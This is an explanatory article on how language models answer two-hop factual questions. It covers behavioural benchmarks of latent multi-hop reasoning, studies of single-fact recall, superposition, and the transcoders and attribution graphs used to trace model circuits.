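# Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for multi-step factual reasoning in language models

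## How a language model answers a question that joins two facts

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas. The model may identify Texas and then its capital, or it may link Dallas directly to Austin because the two names often appear in the same texts.

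Both routes end in the same word, so the answer can't show how the model reached it. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal computations of neural networks. One of their tools is the attribution graph, a map of the internal units that led to one answer on one prompt, with the links between them. Making these graphs is called circuit tracing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt this way and found evidence of both routes operating side by side.

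As Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, a model that joins facts while answering can store each fact once, and a correction to one fact then carries over to every question that depends on it. If the model has instead memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin" as a separate item, editing what it has stored about Texas doesn't change its answer about Dallas.

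### Following the prompt through the model

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each token position keeps a running vector of this kind from the bottom of the model to the top, and this running vector is the residual stream. The model itself is a stack of layers. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. For one position:

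h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention part adds and m(ℓ) is what its MLP adds. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and holds the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers added. Attribution graphs rely heavily on this property, because a plain sum can be split into the contribution of each term.

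Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes an attention pattern, the weights that determine how much information each position receives from itself and from earlier positions. In the Dallas prompt, the position of "Dallas" can therefore receive information from "capital" and "state", which come before it, while the final position, "is", can receive information from the whole prompt.

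The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector into a much longer list of numbers, passes each of those through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original size:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The entries of the long list in the middle are the MLP's neurons. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. This common distinction is a rule of thumb, and some of the evidence below conflicts with it.

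After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "is" into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, and here "Austin" has the highest probability. One run from prompt to prediction is called a forward pass.

A language model produces one token per forward pass, then runs again with that token appended to its input. If it writes a chain of thought such as "Dallas is in Texas" before answering, later passes can read the word "Texas", and the pass that produces the answer only has to look up the state's capital. If the model answers "Austin" immediately, any use of Texas has to happen within a single pass, with earlier layers identifying the state before later layers look up its capital.

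### Hops, bridge entities and shortcuts

Each fact in such a chain is a hop. Yang and colleagues write a fact as a triple of entity, relation and entity, so the Dallas question joins (Dallas, state, Texas) to (Texas, capital, Austin). If relations are treated as functions, the question is capital(state(Dallas)). The bridge entity is the answer to the first hop and the start of the second, in this case Texas. Yang and colleagues' running example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" makes a useful comparison because it has the same answer but needs only one hop.

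*Hopping Too Late* (2024) singles out two positions in a prompt of this kind, the last token of the starting entity and the last token of the prompt. In the Dallas prompt, these are "Dallas" and "is". By "Dallas", the model has processed a full description of the bridge entity ("the state containing Dallas"), and at "is" it has to produce the answer.

A shortcut is a direct association from the starting entity to the final answer that bypasses the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt that asks where the Summer Olympics were held in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and ends with "the country of". The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model may have seen Johansson's name and "United States" together so often in training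 that it doesn't need the year. Yang and colleagues also worry that a model could guess from the relation alone, because "United States" often follows "the country of", whoever the question is about. They consider a question open to shortcuts if a model can answer it correctly from only part of the wording.

A correct answer to the Dallas prompt is weak evidence for two-step reasoning, because Dallas and Austin are big cities in the same state and many documents mention both. The model can also use more than one route. The 2024 paper with the "Superstition" example describes predictions as likely to draw on several pathways at once, from shallow word association to joining facts, and reports tests for a two-hop pathway even where that pathway was not the dominant one.

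### Why single neurons are hard to read

To find a language model's representation of Texas, one has to know what form it takes. Individual neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no apparent connection. A model therefore usually has no single neuron that is strongly active when the text concerns Texas and silent otherwise.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a network to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles to each other and dropped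 the other three. It kept more than two when the features were sparse (rarely active), by letting their directions overlap.

A small example shows why this can work. Five features can be represented in two dimensions by five directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Turning on one feature at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its two neighbours, and negative readings on the other two features. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. This method fails when both neighbours of an inactive feature are on at once, because the inactive feature then reads 0.62 and remains above zero after the subtraction. If features are rare enough, that seldom happens, and the network can represent five features in two dimensions. However,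 each dimension then responds to several features, which makes the network harder to inspect.

This is less certain in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Researchers needed a better unit than the neuron. They now train a second network to describe each of the model's activations using only a few units from a very large set. These learned units are called features. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas, or being about to name a capital. Lindsey and colleagues took their features from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to replace the model's MLPs. People usually name a feature by reading text samples on which it is active, so the names are rough. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen,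 Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, describes current techniques for finding features as imperfect but good enough to build on.

### Finding a concept is not the same as showing that the model uses it

Finding a Texas feature active at the token "Dallas" doesn't prove that the model used it to produce "Austin". The name Dallas might activate Texas features in any sentence, even one about football, and the model might still reach the answer by the shortcut.

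Researchers have long seen this gap between presence and use in work with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property off a model's internal vectors. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing, a 2021 method, with making the gap explicit. The method erases the information a probe has found and tests how the model's behaviour changes. These tests showed that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's task depended on that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the mismatch in both directions in an image model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object positions with high accuracy, but altering those positions no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, altering the object positions flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little about the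 count there. For two-hop questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem found in earlier studies, in which a model often retrieves the right bridge entity but its higher layers then fail to use it.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the bridge entity or a shortcut by changing an internal activation, letting the rest of the forward pass run, and measuring the effect downstream. For the Dallas prompt, they can suppress the Texas features and activate California features in their place. The output should change to Sacramento if the answer depends on the bridge entity, and stay Austin if it depends entirely on the shortcut. This swap is much more informative than suppression alone, because damaging a network can spoil an answer for many reasons, but random damage is unlikely to produce the capital of the specific state the experimenter put in.

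Interventions can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that when researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the model can partly compensate, so a small effect may understate how much the heads normally contribute. They also give a neuroscience example in which an intervention overstates a region's role. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once because it also upsets circuits further along, but birds with a permanent lesion there recover their song. Even a clean swap to Sacramento would not rule out a shortcut. It would show that the state features can steer the answer, but a strong enough California signal might outweigh an existing direct link from Dallas to Austin.

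### The earlier account of single-fact recall

Researchers had already used interventions to develop an account of the simpler case, in which the model looks up one fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a three-run procedure they named causal tracing. They first ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal state. Then they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model generally no longer predicted "Seattle". In the third run they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its recorded value. They measured that state's importance by how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

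The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across more than 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points at that position, compared with 1.6 for attention, while attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. They also made the model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing the weights of a single MLP. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reported a similar structure in a larger model, GPT-J.

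In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested when information from different parts of a prompt reaches the last position. For each of two models, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly and blocked attention from the last position to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this mattered most were earlier. So in a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the relation (ownership) reaches the last position first, followed by information about the subject.

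By then the vector at the subject's position encodes much more than the subject's name. When Geva and colleagues translated this vector into vocabulary tokens, close to half of the top 50 were words associated with the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off a run of early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. The right answer still ranked only about 1,000th on average at this stage. Attention then extracted it. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position in which the final answer was the top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs.

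Both sets of experiments give good support to the broad outline, in which MLPs add attributes at the subject and attention later extracts the requested one. The exact location of a fact is less certain. Meng and colleagues put it in the middle MLPs, whereas Geva and colleagues found it spread over the early ones as well, and found that some attention heads hold subject-to-answer pairs in their own weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) added to the uncertainty by showing that editing weights outside the location identified by causal tracing can also change a fact.

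On this account, early MLPs processing the Dallas prompt add attributes of Dallas, including Texas, at the position of Dallas. They might well add Austin too, as a related city. Later attention could then extract "Austin" directly, and the shortcut would be single-fact recall with Dallas as the subject. The two-step route requires the model to look up Texas and then use it as the subject of a second lookup, and the remaining layers must still be able to supply its capital. The 2022 and 2023 experiments didn't examine this kind of chained lookup.

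## Behavioural tests: do models join facts without writing out the steps?

The easiest way to find out whether a model can join facts is to ask it questions that require two or more of them and count the right answers. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can test even closed commercial models. But the count means little until researchers rule out other reasons why a model might pass or fail.

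### Building a fair test

A model that doesn't know Dallas is in Texas will fail the Dallas question, but that failure doesn't show whether it can join facts. Testers therefore ask about each fact separately and look only at the questions where the model knows every fact. Failures on these questions make up the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* credits to Press and colleagues (2023).

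The model also has to answer without writing anything down first. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("no-CoT" means without chain of thought), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) required each reply to begin with the answer and marked it wrong if it opened with a phrase restating part of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply himself, marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and capped replies at 20 tokens. He still estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

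Shortcuts are harder to remove. For their 2024 benchmark, Yang, Kassner and colleagues dropped questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, along with questions that a model could guess from part of the wording. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so a filter like this is an estimate. For *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed any chain in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighbouring entities. This filter is weaker, because many documents mention two entities together that Wikidata doesn't link.

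Greenblatt linked facts through numbers, which makes the combinations arbitrary. For example, he asked "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to connect the two. He chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided descriptions so common that they work as names. "The 17th US president" is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

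Testing models on invented facts would eliminate shortcuts, but it may understate what they can do with ordinary knowledge. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

### The kind of bridge entity matters

On the benchmark by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, the best models of 2024 correctly answered about 80% of the questions whose bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of those whose bridge was a year, as in the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. Both figures count only cases where the models knew both facts. Performance depends so much on the type of bridge entity that a single average would describe neither group well, and "can models do two-hop reasoning?" is too broad a question for a benchmark.

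### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

More recent tests cover longer chains. Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. They used 200 Wikidata chains for each length from one to six hops, with questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They scored a model on a chain only if it could answer each hop separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three of the large models, joined two remembered facts on 37% to 64% of chains. On chains of four or more hops, none of the three got above 12%.

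The researchers then put the facts into the prompt. They replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models now got every two-hop chain right and at least 94% of the three-hop chains. So these models can follow a short chain without writing out the steps, and most of their trouble at two hops comes from having to retrieve the facts from their weights. A plausible reason is that attention can pick up a fact in the prompt at many different layers, while a fact in the weights is only available at the layers that store it. A model that works out the bridge entity above those layers would be unable to retrieve the next fact.

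Accuracy falls on longer chains even when the prompt contains every fact needed. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 29% at six, and by six hops the other two models were at chance. When Detkov and colleagues replaced the invented names with the real ones, six-hop accuracy rose to between 36% and 71%. They attribute this to models using memory and the prompt together. That may be right, but some of the gain could come from shortcuts, because real names also bring back the associations that the invented names had removed.

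In a second, much harder task from the same work, the prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, and the model had to name a node exactly two steps from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded 9% to 40% of the time, although they could almost always name a direct neighbour. Each node had about three neighbours, no relation such as "director" marked which link to follow, and direct neighbours counted as wrong answers. Having the facts in the prompt is not enough when the model must also keep several branches apart.

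### Frontier models

Greenblatt's test is harder than the Wikidata chains because almost nothing except a number connects one hop to the next. He ran the strongest models with a plain prompt and with the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted after the question as filler.

| Model | 2 hops, plain | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, plain | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
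| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The questions were sound, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when Greenblatt let it reason in writing. Without written reasoning, however, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

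Gemini correctly answered a three-hop question about the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. That number is 34, the 34th state was Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Many of Greenblatt's questions have a number or a year as an intermediate step, and the best models of 2024 nearly always failed when that step was a year. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a rise from about 5% to 60% is too large for the choice of questions alone to explain.

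Accuracy still depends a good deal on which facts are used. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be more familiar, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively suggests that Gemini fell because it is unusually good at recalling who won which award, and the subset left those questions out.

Greenblatt's most revealing comparison separates the number of facts a model needs from the order in which it needs them. To add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died, a model can look up both facts at the same time. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on such questions and Gemini 89.0%. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own, but Opus fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. The harder set left atomic numbers out of its sums, but the models did about as well on sums that included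 them, so this hardly explains the drop. These models have difficulty looking something up with a key they have only just computed, which is what a second hop requires.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Rohan Subramani, 2026) reports stronger results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026. Subramani wrote 24 prompts by hand and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 540 runs per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens on any run. Four of the prompts are versions of one question, each a step longer than the last. In the shortest, the model has to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the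 Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, the scores were 62% and 4%, and when it described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace too, they were 20% and 0%.

All four versions have the same answer, so a lucky fixed guess can't explain Astra's decline. The added hops evidently made the question harder for it. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He also calls the study unsystematic, and running each prompt 50 times doesn't change that, because it only measures how reliably a model answers that prompt.

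Astra has a looped design, in which the same layers process the vectors more than once. Subramani suspects that this gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers after it has found the bridge entity. That would ease the problem that Greenblatt's sums exposed, but neither test examined the model's internals. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports a perfect score for Astra on 1,000 items of an "n-hop lookup" task with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Given Astra's results on Subramani's longer questions, this score doesn't show that it can recall ten facts in a row.

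### What filler tokens do

Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt helps a model name the right chemical element in a multi-step question. The model still writes nothing before it answers, but each number adds a token position with its own residual stream. These extra positions give the model room to work in parallel, but they don't add layers, so a chain of lookups still has to fit into the same depth. Repeating the question helps to a similar degree, and the reason is easier to see. Attention only looks backwards, so the model reads "What element has atomic number" in the first copy before it reaches Tesla's name, but by the second copy it has already read the whole question.

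In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt notes that earlier work found no benefit from filler for models released before 2024, whereas filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The score stayed at 51% when he told the model that the filler numbers were distractors, which suggests that the filler doesn't merely hint that the problem is difficult. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) adds better evidence from open models. On tasks that included a two-hop one, filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. The model can't use positions before the question to work on it, because those positions can't attend to later tokens.

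Filler can also change accuracy without adding useful computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a model that solved 90.6% of a set of multiplication problems without filler. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but lists of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero, apparently by changing how the model responded. Astra gained up to 12 points from filler on competition mathematics and lost up to 14 on another task. The gains Greenblatt reported on two-hop questions probably do come from extra computation, because they grew steadily with the amount of filler, but that computation can't be identified from accuracy alone.

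### Why a right answer doesn't reveal the route

The frontier scores are hard to explain if models only repeat stored pairs of questions and answers. A hundred starting facts and ten follow-up questions already give a thousand combinations, and nobody has written most of them down. A model that gets 60% of such questions right must be combining facts somehow.

That conclusion applies to the test as a whole, but a model may use a shortcut on one question and two steps on another. Even after filtering, some answers may come from associations the filter missed, or from a guess that the first hop only narrowed down. One check is to swap the starting entity for one with a different bridge. A model that keeps giving the original answer probably isn't following the chain. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model followed the chain, however. If Dallas becomes Oakland and the answer changes from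 Austin to Sacramento, the model may have gone through California, or it may have a separate shortcut for Oakland.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but solved only 11 or 12 of the chains on the first phrasing. They typically answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that does this has probably completed the first hop, but a plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish it from a model that failed the first hop. Some of the correct answers are also doubtful evidence of two-hop reasoning. For example, one chain runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, but a model could connect the Eiffel Tower directly with Paris.

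The Dallas question has the same weakness. Lindsey and colleagues traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did very poorly on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, so the model's general record gives no reason to expect two-step reasoning here. Any evidence that it used Texas as an intermediate step has to come from its activations on that prompt.

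## Cross-layer transcoders: replacing MLPs with readable features

To find features in a model's activations, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild each of the model's vectors from a few active features:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's vector and f is a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature responds to x, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. The function σ sets weak responses to zero, and b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Researchers train the SAE to make x̂ close to x while activating few features.

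### Why describing activations is not enough

An SAE might find a Texas feature before an MLP and an Austin feature after it. This doesn't explain how one led to the other, because the SAE only describes the vectors, not what the MLP does to them.

The MLP's nonlinearity makes it difficult to trace how one feature affects another. Take a neuron that computes max(0, p + q − 1), where p is the strength of a Texas feature and q the strength of a "capital" feature. Raising p from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron at 0 if q is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if q is 1. The Texas feature's effect on this neuron therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. A real SAE feature usually involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

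*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of testing on a single prompt. Changing that feature on one prompt can show that a later feature depends on it there. But it doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes has no effect on it.

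Their solution was the transcoder. Two earlier groups had proposed the idea without exploring it, and Dunefsky and colleagues developed it into a method for tracing circuits. A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's. The second part is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the constant λ.

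A transcoder is nonlinear too, but its only nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold. In the example above, a "Texas and capital" feature would receive p + q and switch on above 1, and it would be easy to see how much of the sum came from Texas. For two features at the same token position, the contribution of an earlier feature i to the input of a later feature j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder vector and eⱼ is the encoder vector of feature j. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the product in brackets stays the same after training. Contributions that pass through attention are also linear, provided the attention patterns are held fixed.

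Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by working out what randomly chosen features in GPT-2 small responded to, without looking at the text that activated them. One feature received strong input from features for semicolons, surnames, opening brackets and years such as 1973. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the hidden examples confirmed this. This test is more convincing than labeling a feature after reading the examples, because the examples could have contradicted the guess. In a separate blind comparison, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so the new training target didn't seem to make features harder to interpret.

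### From one layer to all later layers

Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the output of their own layer's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues based their attribution graphs on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that the features at layer ℓ read, and m(ℓ) the output of the original MLP there. The feature activations are

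z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Each feature learns its own threshold during training. Unlike an ordinary ReLU with a negative offset, JumpReLU can remove weak responses without reducing strong ones.

The CLT then estimates the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

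m̂(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors that features at layer k use to write to layer ℓ. A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model can therefore have 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18. These vectors can point in different directions, so the feature can write different things to different layers.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared errors over all layers:

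L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖m̂(ℓ) − m(ℓ)‖²

The sparsity penalty adds up a cost for every feature i at every layer:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ(ℓ)‖ · zᵢ(ℓ))

Here Wᵢ(ℓ) is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and ‖Wᵢ(ℓ)‖ is its length. Multiplying the activation by this length prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1, so each active feature adds at most λ to the penalty, however strongly it activates. The total penalty thus approximates a count of active features. The constant c controls how quickly each feature's penalty levels off.

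### Why features that write to many layers shorten a graph

Models often repeat the same signal over several layers. One likely reason is that residual stream vectors tend to grow with depth, and each layer rescales its input before reading it. An early layer's output therefore shrinks relative to the rest of the stream unless later layers write it again.

In a graph built from PLTs, each repetition appears as another feature. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report that the PLT graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph replaced with features at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to follow and less likely to be broken by a feature that a transcoder failed to learn.

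The sparsity penalty encourages this merging. Suppose four layers write the same signal at strength 1, with c and λ also set to 1. Four separate features would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05. One feature with four decoder vectors of length 1 would have a penalty of tanh(2), or about 0.96, because the concatenated vectors have length 2.

But this saving is the same whether the original model computed the signal once or recomputed it at each layer. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other, but the CLT graph showed none of this. If the original model has such a loop, the shorter CLT graph misrepresents the model. A later section examines whether the same pressure can hide a real intermediate step such as Texas.

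### How closely the replacement matches the original

After training a CLT, researchers can run the model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's estimate. This version is called the replacement model, and its attention works as usual. Running it is a demanding test of the CLT, because an error at one layer changes the input to the features at the next layer, and the CLT was trained only on the original model's activations.

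Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model on short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding books. They kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly with confidence below 80%. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's in 50% of these cases.

This percentage doesn't apply to text in general. The test excludes confident predictions, which makes it harder because many of those are easy to reproduce. It also excludes the original model's mistakes, so it doesn't measure how well the replacement reproduces wrong answers. Still, in half of the selected cases the features alone led to a different top token, so they can't replace the MLPs without some correction.

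They also measured how closely the features reproduced the MLP outputs, and how many features were active at each token.

| Original model | Features in largest CLT | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 | about 3 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 | about 16 billion |

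The error for Haiku is nearly twice as high, even though its CLT has three times as many features. If these are squared errors, like the training loss, the missing part of a typical Haiku MLP output is about 0.47 times as long as the output itself (the square root of 0.217). The error may also be larger for some concepts than for others. Ameisen and colleagues attribute some of it to CLTs being too small to learn a feature for every concept the model knows, so there may be no feature for the bridge entity in a question about an obscure town.

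The CLT activates 235 features per token, so a ten-token prompt activates about 2,350, far too many to read one by one.

To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values recorded from the original model, and add back the part of each MLP output that the CLT fails to reproduce. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because adding back the errors would produce an exact match even with a very poor CLT.

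A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better replacement. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared PLTs for Google's open model Gemma 3 4B with a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP and passes their combined output through one trained linear map. This replacement reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

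Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% to 83% of feature activations. The other features were much less stable across training runs. The researchers trained two transcoders, each with a million features, that differed only in their random starting weights. Just 22,000 or so features had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. The matching rule is strict, so it would probably miss a feature that the second run split into narrower ones. But the low match rate suggests that the exact set of features in a graph depends partly on chance.

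Transcoders have an advantage over single neurons with specific concepts. In a test on common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while single neurons almost never did. A Texas feature could well be this specific, which would make it easier to read than any neuron but less certain to reappear in another training run.

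Most of this evidence comes from PLTs. In a preliminary check of two open CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were the least similar to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that these cross-layer connections, which make CLT graphs short, don't follow the original model's computation.

### Open tools and the models they cover

The 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku are private, so other researchers need tools for open models. The main one is circuit-tracer, a software library that computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users change feature activations. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which announced the release in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The website Neuronpedia runs the same method in a browser. Its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues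 published their replication by five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind supplied many of the transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2*, its second collection, covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3 but includes CLTs only for the two smallest (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for several other model families, and Jakob Hansen has pointed users to CLTs for Qwen3 that work with the same library. These sources give the following coverage as of late 2026.

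| Model family | Sizes with PLTs | Sizes with CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | available separately |
| GPT-OSS | none listed | 20B |

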